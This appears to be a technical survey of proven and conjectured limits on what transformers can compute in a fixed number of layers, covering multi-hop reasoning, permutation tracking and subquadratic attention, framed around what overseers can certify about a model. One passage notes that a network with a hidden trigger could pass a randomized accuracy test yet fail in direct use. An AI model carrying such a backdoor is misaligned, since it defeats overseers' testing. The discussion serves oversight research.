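The theorem rules out only smaller networks that are right on every input. Unlike the one-layer theorem, it gives no minimum error rate for smaller networks, so a tester could not establish by sampling inputs that a network is accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

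### Why full attention needs fewer layers

Encoders are transformers in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones. Chen and colleagues point out that an encoder can do the same task with a number of layers proportional to log L. In the first layer, every position reads the query, which turns each step into an ordinary function of one argument. The network can then combine neighbouring functions in parallel, so that eight functions become four, then two, then one.

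A decoder could do the same if the prompt began with the query. The positions for each function could then read both the query and the next function in the chain, which the prompt lists earlier. So the lower bound depends on the order of the prompt as well as on the task.

Nobody has proved a comparable bound for encoders, and one is likely to be hard to prove. Encoders with a fixed number of layers can simulate certain shallow circuits whose gates count or weigh their inputs, so a proof that small encoders cannot do a task would also show that small circuits of this kind cannot do it. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to improve the bounds for such circuits, but the strongest known ones show only that the number of wires must grow slightly faster than the input length. Chen and colleagues' proof avoids this barrier because it relies on decoders being unable to attend to later tokens.

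### Hops that a decoder can combine

Even a decoder needs only a few layers for some chains, such as k-hop induction, the longer version of the copying task from the previous section. In baebcabebdea, the first jump from the final a leads to b and the second leads to c. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, with one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k.

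The method is again to double the distance with each layer. Once one layer has computed where each position's jump leads, the next can look up the jump from that destination, which gives the result of two jumps. The following layer gives four jumps, and the one after that eight. These results can be computed in advance because each jump depends only on earlier text, not on a later query. A million-token input has room for fewer than a million jumps, so 21 layers are enough for any k.

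Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers on inputs of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. Four-layer networks did well up to 4 hops, five-layer networks up to 8, and six-layer networks up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained networks' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of the doubling method.

The lower bound for k hops depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is about massively parallel computation. In this model, many machines, each too small to hold the whole input, work in rounds and exchange messages between rounds. The conjecture is that they need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Since these machines can simulate a transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, a transformer that did k hops in far fewer than log k layers would refute the conjecture. The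 bound applies when k grows as a power of the input length, up to its square root, and the heads' combined width is sufficiently smaller than k. It doesn't specify a constant, so it doesn't rule out any particular number of layers for an actual model.

### Whether the multi-layer bounds bind

For 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits, H × d × p is 65,536, or 2^16. The multi-layer theorem then applies only to prompts of at least 2^(16 × 16^L) tokens. The table compares this with the one-layer theorem, which also applies to a 32-layer network if no head uses the output of an earlier head.

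| What the theorem excludes | Source | Smallest input |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Peng and colleagues | Functions on about 5,300 elements |
| 32 layers with all heads working side by side | Peng and colleagues | Functions on about 125,000 elements |
| One layer | Chen and colleagues | 2^256 tokens |
| Two layers | Chen and colleagues | 2^4096 tokens |

2^256 is about 10^77, so no prompt will ever be long enough. The simple form of the inequality is a slight exaggeration, but the functions that the proof uses against two layers would still take more than 2^2200 tokens to write down. At a million tokens, the one-layer condition requires H × d × p to be at most 2.4. Chen and colleagues assume a precision p of at least log2 n, which is 20 bits here, so no network can meet this condition.

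Much of the gap comes from the method of proof, since for one layer a direct count gives a threshold in the thousands. Later work has extended the method without removing the gap. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies networks that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. It proves that L − 1 ordinary layers cannot do the task even with a very large number of linear-attention layers between them, but the inputs in the proof can be as long as (Hdp)^(4 × 16^L) tokens. Whether a similar bound holds for plain k-hop questions also appears to be open, as *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes, because Chen and colleagues' functions take two arguments.

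Wang (2026), in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, studies transformers that save memory by keeping only s positions available for attention in each layer. Wang proves that following a chain of k pointers through a table of n entries takes such a transformer at least (k − 1)/s layers and also at least log2 n/(Hdp) layers. Wang also shows that one common type of argument cannot improve on these bounds at realistic sizes. Wang conjectures a stronger bound, in which the two requirements multiply, and identifies the step missing from its proof.

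Wang does prove the barrier itself. It applies to arguments that cut the chain into sections and count how many different results each section can have. Each result is one of n table entries, so specifying it takes about 20 bits for a table of a million entries, while a single layer can deliver 65,536 bits. Such an argument can never show that a section needs more than one layer, which leaves a bound of about k/s, or one layer for an ordinary model that keeps every position. Wang acknowledges that the barrier may look like a tautology. It doesn't affect the one-layer theorem, which counts whole functions, because specifying a whole function takes n log2 n bits.

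### Answering without written steps

Experimenters have also studied the question by asking language models multi-hop questions and requiring an immediate answer. The main difficulty is ruling out shortcuts. A model may have seen the singer's and the physicist's names in the same document, or may guess a common answer.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested models on questions that require combining two facts, and excluded those whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models could still combine the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out shortcuts by teaching models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts. The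 models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested newer models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The answers varied enough that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
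|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more positions to compute with but no more layers, so the large improvement suggests that the number of layers was not the only limit on the models' scores.

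Later in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put that OpenAI model's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Looking for the intermediate answer

Researchers have also looked inside models for the intermediate answer. *MicroLens* (2026) examines how Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the position of "Dallas", a tool that translates internal vectors into words outputs "Texas". Replacing the Texas vector with the California one changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate answer. At another position, Texas is just as easy to read, but replacing it has no effect. Without a replacement test, a readable intermediate answer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

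The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It answered 55 of 97 questions about capitals correctly, and most of its errors gave the intermediate answer, such as Florida for a question about Tampa. Similarly, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) could often extract the intermediate answer from Llama 3.1 8B when the model immediately answered correctly. Asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, the model says "Athens", and "Plato" can appear in its internal state.

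With more hops, the final answer can become decodable at an earlier layer than an intermediate one. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which they could decode each answer in the chain. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer became decodable at the position of the question's subject only at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They saw no such inversion on two-hop questions, which most earlier studies had used.

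Shortcuts may explain part of this. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it got every separate fact right, while much stronger models were near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. The two sets differ in other ways too, but Greenblatt made a particular effort to prevent shortcuts.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found a similar change in a model that reasons by passing vectors, rather than words, from one step to the next. The intermediate results were visible in those vectors on arithmetic chains of two or three hops, but most were not on chains of four or more.

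### Whether the theorems predicted this

Peng and colleagues presented the weakness their theorem proves as a possible root cause of false answers in language models, and suspected that networks with many layers share it. Chen and colleagues wrote that their theorem gives a theoretical justification for the failures that experimenters had found on multi-step tasks. The numbers don't support either explanation for the experiments above.

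The theorems don't apply when a model recalls facts from its weights. Faye's message has to be long because Xavier doesn't know her function, f. If f is the list of Nobel laureates and the weights contain that list, Xavier already knows f, and a single layer can fetch the birth year and then use its feed-forward network to look up the laureate. The theorems also can't explain why the same models do well when the intermediate answer is a country and badly when it is a year, since both kinds of question have two hops.

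Greenblatt ran one test that does match the theorems' setting, with the table for each hop in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two or three hops and was right more than 75% of the time on four. The tables were far too small for the theorems to imply failure. Repetition may help because the positions that hold the tables in the second copy can attend to the question in the first. Encoders need fewer layers for the same reason, since their table positions can also attend to the question.

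Training seems to explain the failures better. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models learned facts about 100,000 invented people. For a held-out group of these people, the models could usually name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they almost never correctly answered a question that combined the two facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares ways of teaching a model a new fact. With several common methods, models correctly answered 36–45% of two-hop questions when the internal state for the intermediate answer mostly resembled the new entity, and 14–24% when it didn't. The later layers apparently need the intermediate answer in a form they can already use.

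The order of the layers may matter as well. If a model stores the second fact in its early layers, the intermediate answer can arrive too late to retrieve it, even in a very deep network. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* suggests that looping (running the same layers more than once) helps because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. Writing out the steps has a similar effect, since each new token starts again at the first layer. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), letting models write out their reasoning corrected 70–75% of the multi-hop errors they had made despite having learned the separate facts.

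## Tracking permutations: a bound that rests on an unproved conjecture

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone rearranges them repeatedly. Each move is a permutation, one of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the task is to say where every cup ends up. Researchers call such problems state tracking because the solver has to follow a state that changes with each input. A more practical example is working out what a computer program does as it swaps and updates its variables.

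Tracking permutations is also function composition, but the functions in the previous section were large tables, and most of the chains were short. Here each function has only five entries, and the chain is as long as the input. Giving Alice the first half of the moves and Bob the second reveals little about this task, because Alice can multiply her moves into a single permutation with the same effect and send it to Bob in seven bits. Theorists therefore compare the transformer with a Boolean circuit instead.

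### TC0, NC1 and Barrington's theorem

A circuit handles inputs of one length, so solving a problem for all lengths takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. A problem is in the class TC0 if some family of circuits built from threshold gates solves it with a depth that stays the same for every n and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A threshold gate can have any number of incoming wires and outputs 1 when at least (or at most) a set number of them carry a 1. A problem is in the class NC1 if some family of circuits solves it using gates with at most two incoming wires and a depth proportional to log n.

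A circuit of two-input gates can do a threshold gate's counting in depth proportional to log n, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, but the usual conjecture is that they differ (TC0 ≠ NC1).

In 1986 David Barrington proved that multiplying permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that the problem is in NC1 and a simple conversion turns every other problem in NC1 into it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) therefore treats permutations as a model for state tracking in general.

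The conversion replaces a circuit with a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and supplies one of two permutations, depending on the bit. If the circuit outputs 0, the product of these permutations is the identity, which moves nothing. If it outputs 1, the product is a five-cycle, which moves all five cups around a single loop.

The main step is computing AND. Suppose list P produces the five-cycle σ when one condition is true and the identity otherwise, and list Q does the same with the five-cycle τ for another condition. The list for AND runs P, then Q, then a list that undoes P, then one that undoes Q. If either condition is false, its lists produce the identity and the other two cancel, so the product is the identity. If both are true, the product is στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹, which is another five-cycle for a suitable choice of σ and τ. NOT requires only one more fixed permutation,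 and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth c log2 n gives a list of at most about n^(2c) instructions.

With four cups or fewer, the method fails because repeating the στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹ step eventually gives the identity regardless of the conditions. Three cups are provably easier because, as Li and colleagues explain, it is enough to count swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3, and constant-depth threshold circuits can do both.

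### Why a fixed number of layers should fail

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and each value it computes has a number of bits proportional to log n.

The proof uses lookup tables. A function of c log2 n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 and size about n^c can store all the answers. Such circuits can compute the comparison between two positions and the feed-forward network. The only step that involves all n positions at once is the sum in each attention head, and threshold gates can add n such numbers at some constant depth s. A transformer with L layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L, regardless of input length.

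If such a transformer tracked five cups correctly at every length, then by Barrington's theorem every problem in NC1 would be in TC0. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer exists, and a transformer-based system that tracks cups at every length must do more sequential work on longer inputs, either by using more layers or by writing out intermediate steps. A model with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately would then have to follow a rule that fails at some length, even if it passes every test on shorter inputs.

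*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of n. The same holds if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n, so going beyond TC0 this way requires the number of tokens to grow faster than log n.

The resource premise again depends on the architecture. Some newer language models include recurrent layers, which update a stored state after every token. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), one variant of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, can track any finite-state system over inputs of any length with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision. An overseer who mistook such a model for an ordinary transformer would wrongly conclude that it must fail on long inputs.

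### Whether the conjecture is still open

Complexity theorists have a reason to expect that separating TC0 from NC1 will be hard. Most known proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function rely on a property that no function computable by small circuits has, that a large share of all functions have, and that a computer can check efficiently from a function's full table of values. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such proofs natural and showed in the 1990s that they conflict with cryptography. An efficient check for the property would distinguish the functions of small circuits from random ones, but TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers designed to look random to every efficient test. If those functions are secure, no natural proof can show that a problem requires more than TC0.

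*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems dated August 2026, gives the figures behind the weak wire bounds mentioned in the previous section. A threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to compute whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s. For a million bits and a depth of 10, this is only about 0.2% more than a million wires. Yet a modest improvement would prove that TC0 and NC1 are different. It would be enough to show that a bound of the same form holds for an NC1-complete problem with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41.

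The question was still open in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* listed TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption. That month Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as open the even more basic question of whether TC0 contains all of NEXP, a class with problems far harder than tracking cups.

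Since AI systems refuted several other standard conjectures in 2026, an overseer should not treat this one as nearly certain just because it is widely believed. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that if a transformer trained on an NC1-complete problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, this would hint that the problem is in TC0, contrary to the conjecture. So an overseer who saw a fixed-depth model succeed on ever longer inputs would have some reason to doubt the conjecture, as well as reason to expect the model to fail eventually.

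### How far a real model's layers can reach

The theorem doesn't establish the input length at which a particular model must fail. A 16-bit model of width 10,000 has 160,000 bits at each position, which is about 8,000 times log2(n) when the input length n is a million. The lookup tables in the proof would then need about n^8000 gates, which TC0 allows because 8,000 is a fixed power. A circuit that did the arithmetic directly would be far smaller, but the conjecture doesn't limit such circuits at any particular length either.

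Known constructions show that deep networks can handle very long inputs. A network can multiply neighbouring moves in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) used this idea to simulate any machine with finitely many states in a number of layers proportional to log n. That design needed different weights for each input length and left out the standard residual connections, which carry each position's list past a layer and add the layer's output to it.

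Merrill and Sabharwal removed these restrictions in 2025. In their main construction, a network runs the same block of eight layers about log2 n times and works at every length. If the designer can choose the weights for a particular maximum length, 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By this formula, 32 layers can track 64 moves, 80 can track 262,144, and 100 can track about 8.4 million. (The paper's introduction gives 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 because it omits the formula's rounding.) The construction assumes idealized attention heads that attend only to the best-matching positions.

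The certificate therefore does not apply at the lengths where people use models. If a 100-layer model gives the right answer after 10,000 moves, an overseer cannot infer that it wrote out any steps, because one forward pass is deep enough to compute the answer.

Trained networks followed the predicted pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves, drawn from the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For each network size, they recorded the furthest position at which the best training run was still at least 95% accurate. At a width of 512, with 6 to 24 layers, doubling the number of moves tracked at this accuracy took about 4.8 more layers. With six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, doubling the width added only about seven moves. Their fitted formulas predict that a 24-layer network can track about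 310 moves, and that a six-layer network would need a width of roughly 2^49 to do the same.

### Bounds that need no conjecture

Actual networks store numbers at a fixed precision, which doesn't grow with the input. Theorists can prove limits outright for one theoretical model of such networks. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) study transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, except during the sums inside attention, and receive no information about token positions. They prove that these transformers can do exactly what programs in a small language called C-RASP can do. A C-RASP program counts how many earlier positions meet a condition and compares the counts. Conditions can contain further counts, and each level of nesting corresponds to one transformer layer.

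*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* explains what this implies for state tracking. It sorts tasks into four levels, which correspond to kinds of assignment in a computer program:

1. Variables that get a value once and keep it.
2. Variables that can get a new value, such as x = 2.
3. Variables that change by reference to themselves, such as x = x + 5.
4. Variables that can take each other's values, as in a swap.

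The transformers that Yang and colleagues study cannot do every task on the second level, and they can do no task beyond it. They cannot even track two cups, because that requires knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is a third-level task. The conjecture matters only if precision may grow with log n. In that case, transformers with idealized attention can do every task on the first three levels, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, they can do no task beyond them.

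Yang and colleagues also prove exactly how many layers some tasks need. Their language L_k contains the strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbba is in L_3. A transformer with k layers can recognize L_(k+2) at every length but not L_(k+3). The proof restricts the inputs step by step, making one layer after another unnecessary, until a single layer remains. That layer can count symbols but is largely insensitive to their order, so it cannot recognize what is left of the language. The result also holds for several common ways of giving a transformer position information.

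The table shows how well their trained networks did with the number of layers that the theorem requires and with one layer fewer.

| Language | Layers required | Accuracy with one fewer | Accuracy with the required number |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| L_6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| L_8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| L_10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| L_12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

This bound contains no unknown constant. If a ten-layer network of this kind recognized L_12 at every length, all ten layers would have to build on one another, by the same argument as for copying. But the bound still applies only to networks that succeed at every length, and shallower networks can recognize the same strings up to a limited length.

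### From random inputs to all inputs

Testing on a sample cannot establish the perfect accuracy that the multi-layer theorem in the previous section requires. Permutation tracking is unusual in that accuracy on random inputs implies something about every input, through a standard method called random self-reduction.

Let the moves be g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, and write products in the order in which the moves happen. Choose random permutations r₁, …, rₙ, let r₀ be the identity, and replace each move gᵢ with

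hᵢ = rᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ rᵢ.

In the product of the new moves, each random permutation except the last meets its own inverse and cancels. With three moves,

h₁h₂h₃ = (g₁r₁)(r₁⁻¹g₂r₂)(r₂⁻¹g₃r₃) = g₁g₂g₃r₃.

The tester gives the network the new moves and multiplies its answer by rₙ⁻¹ to get the answer to the original problem.

The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was. Once r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ are fixed, each of the 120 choices for rᵢ gives a different hᵢ, so every sequence of n moves is equally likely. A network that is right on 90% of random sequences therefore answers any particular problem correctly with probability 90%. If the tester repeats the procedure 25 times with new random permutations and takes the majority answer, the probability of error is about 1 in 6 million.

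The tester's own computation is too shallow to explain the success. Each hᵢ depends on only three permutations, so a circuit can compute them all in parallel at constant depth. It can also do the 25 runs in parallel and count the votes with threshold gates. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth transformer cannot even stay above 60% accuracy on random sequences at every length, because enough repetitions would turn it into a family of constant-depth circuits that are right on every input.

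This makes the behavioural premise much easier to check at any one length. If a network correctly answers a thousand random sequences of that length, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such sequences is below 0.3%. The result also covers shorter problems, because the tester can pad them with moves that leave the cups in place before randomizing.

But the guarantee applies to the network combined with the randomizing procedure. A network with a hidden trigger, like the one in the addition example, could pass the test and still fail when someone uses it directly. Random self-reduction also extends success from almost all inputs to all inputs only at the lengths tested. The certificate requires success at every length, which no finite test can establish, because a network that is perfect at 1,000 moves may fail at 1,001.

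### What trained models do

Current models do fail on long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a set of problems on all four levels with up to 64,000 assignments. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The theorems do not imply failure at these lengths, since 80 layers are deep enough to handle them.

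Small networks with 275 million parameters, trained directly on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, also departed from the theory in places. Ordinary transformers didn't fully learn the fourth level even at their training lengths, although log-depth constructions exist for it. Networks made of Gated DeltaNet layers learned it at those lengths, and the more expressive variant kept working up to about ten times the training length, though in theory it can work at every length.

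Li and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to track permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves each, for three objects and for five, and trained language models to give the arrangement after every move. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers. They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- *Sequential:* apply one move per layer.
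- *Parallel:* compute the whole product in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects.
- *Associative:* combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, as in the constructions above.
- *Parity-associative:* first work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then find the rest of the answer by the associative method.

To tell the sequential and associative algorithms apart, the team changed the first move of a sequence, then restored the model's original internal values one layer at a time, for all positions up to a chosen point. If the original answer returned, the model was still using information from those positions at that layer. The number of positions that must be restored should grow by one with each layer under the sequential algorithm and roughly double under the associative one. The team also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers,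 to predict the arrangement, or just its parity, from each layer's internal values.

The models fell into two groups, which matched the associative and parity-associative algorithms. In the parity-associative group, probes could read the parity in early layers, well before they could read the full arrangement. Some heads in this group attended almost only to moves made of an odd number of swaps. In one such model trained on three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd moves at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in a comparable associative model did so at more than about 3%. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary signs of each algorithm but do not prove that a model follows it exactly.

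Even the order of the training examples could affect which of the two mechanisms a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative mechanism otherwise. First training a model to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity-associative mechanism.

None of these differences follows from the lower bound. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the bound rules out using the parallel algorithm to track five objects at every length. The parallel algorithm is possible for three objects, but the team found no model that used it. Both mechanisms they did find need more layers as n grows, in proportion to log n, so a bound on depth cannot distinguish them.

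The two mechanisms behave differently on sequences longer than those in training. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, but the associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. When parity-associative models began to get the arrangement wrong, they still got its parity right on somewhat longer sequences, whereas associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

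## Comparing all pairs: bounds that lost their support in 2026

The permutation bound depends on a conjecture that is still open, but AI systems have refuted the conjecture that a well-known group of bounds on running time depends on. Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its running time grows with the square of the input length, and engineers have looked for faster designs. Some, such as Performer and Reformer, approximate attention, while others, such as Mamba, replace it with a mechanism whose running time is almost proportional to the length.

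In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) argued that every subquadratic alternative fails at some task a transformer can do. They showed that a very small transformer can do certain document-comparison tasks, and that no truly subquadratic algorithm can do them if a popular conjecture holds. An algorithm is truly subquadratic if its running time is at most proportional to n^(2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, so n^1.9 qualifies but n²/log n does not.

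### From orthogonal vectors to documents

The proof starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two vectors in a list of n vectors of 0s and 1s have an inner product of zero, meaning they never have a 1 in the same position. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves this problem in time O(n^(2−ε)) for vectors of length c log n.

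Alman and Yu represent each document as a vector with a 1 for every keyword it contains. They measure the similarity of two documents by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose a model could find the least similar pair in any collection. It could then solve orthogonal vectors in three steps:

1. If some vector is all zeros, answer yes, because it is orthogonal to every other vector.
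2. Otherwise, present the vectors to the model as documents and ask for the least similar pair.
3. Answer yes if that pair's inner product is zero.

The cosine is never negative here and is zero exactly when two vectors are orthogonal, so the model must return an orthogonal pair if one exists. The extra steps take time proportional to the size of the input, so a truly subquadratic model would refute the conjecture. This holds even if the model only has to come within a factor of a million of the lowest similarity, since a million times zero is zero.

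The lower bound for finding the most similar pair needs a more complicated proof and longer lists of keywords, whose length must grow faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. If the pair must have one document from each of two collections, c log n keywords are again enough.

Alman and Yu also show how a single attention head can solve orthogonal vectors. At position i, the head gives vector j a weight of n^(−3s), where s is the inner product of the two vectors. The weight is 1 if they are orthogonal and at most 1/n³ otherwise. An extra blank vector always has weight 1 and contributes nothing to the output, so it absorbs the attention when vector i has no orthogonal partner. The head's output at position i is then at least 1/(n + 1) if vector i has a partner and less than 1/n^1.5 if it has none. A final network, which in this simplified model reads all the positions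 at once, checks for a large output. An ordinary transformer would need another layer to collect the results.

### When attention itself can be fast

This head needs attention scores that differ by at least 3 ln n, which is about 41 for a million vectors. Josh Alman and Zhao Song had already connected the size of such numbers to running time in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023). If the entries of the vectors being compared are small enough, an algorithm can approximate attention's output in nearly linear time. If larger entries are allowed, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (explained below) implies that no truly subquadratic algorithm can approximate it accurately.

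Small entries help because a low-degree polynomial can then approximate the exponential function in attention. This turns the n-by-n table of weights into a product of two thin matrices, so the algorithm never has to write out the full table. *Poly-attention* (2026) applies the same method to a more general form of attention.

### What the bounds would have certified

If a model found the least similar pair in every collection of documents, whatever its size, Alman and Yu's theorem would certify that the model's total work, including any text it wrote and any tool it called, was not truly subquadratic. An overseer could use this to check a developer's description of the architecture, or to predict that a model with nearly linear running time must fail on some large collection. However, the theorem would not show that the model compared the documents pair by pair.

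Alman and Song's bound would have certified that if an attention routine was truly subquadratic and closely approximated attention on every input it accepted, those inputs could not include the larger entries.

Neither certificate was practical even while the hypothesis stood. Both bounds concern the worst case, so a tester who samples collections cannot establish the behavioural premise. The bounds also hold only in the limit. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, even if its attention takes almost no computation. On n documents of ℓ words, it performs about 2 × 10^12 × nℓ operations. Comparing every pair directly, with ℓ keywords per document, takes about n²ℓ operations. A linear-time model of this size therefore performs enough operations to compare all the pairs in a collection of up to about two trillion documents.

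### The chain of assumptions

The orthogonal vectors conjecture drew much of its credibility from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which is about the satisfiability problem k-SAT. The input to k-SAT is a list of clauses over N true-or-false variables, where each clause joins at most k variables or their negations with OR. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Trying every assignment takes about 2^N steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cN) for some constant c > 0. SETH is that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^((1−ε)N).

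To turn a k-SAT formula into vectors, one splits its N variables into two halves and lists all 2^(N/2) assignments to each half. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each list, are orthogonal exactly when the combined assignment makes every clause true.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives a small example:

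(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁).

If x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the x vector is (1, 0, 0). If y₁ is true and y₂ is false, the y vector is (0, 1, 1). These are orthogonal, so the combined assignment satisfies the formula. If both y's are false, the y vector becomes (1, 1, 0), and the inner product is 1 because the first clause fails.

Each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors, so an algorithm running in time n^(2−ε) would solve k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε/2)N), contrary to SETH. A standard preliminary step reduces the number of clauses, which keeps the vectors to length c log n. SETH therefore implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which implies Alman and Yu's bound for documents. Nobody has proved either converse.

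### The refutations of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm for k-SAT that refutes ETH. Its exponent is proportional to N log log N/√(log N), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of N. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies' results have computer-checked proofs. By the end of November there was also an elementary refutation, which Cook describes as simpler in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

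*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one version of OpenAI's method with the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Because the clauses share x₂, the algorithm can't count their solutions separately. It therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, which makes the total count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause involves only x₃, so the clauses separate and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the line's slope of −2, the algorithm recovers the true count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the hard part is finding enough values of T at which the formula nearly separates.

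Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two other central hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The hypotheses were that 3SUM needs time n^(2−o(1)) and APSP needs time n^(3−o(1)), meaning that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount. The new algorithms solve 3SUM in time n^1.9992 and APSP in time n^2.9995.

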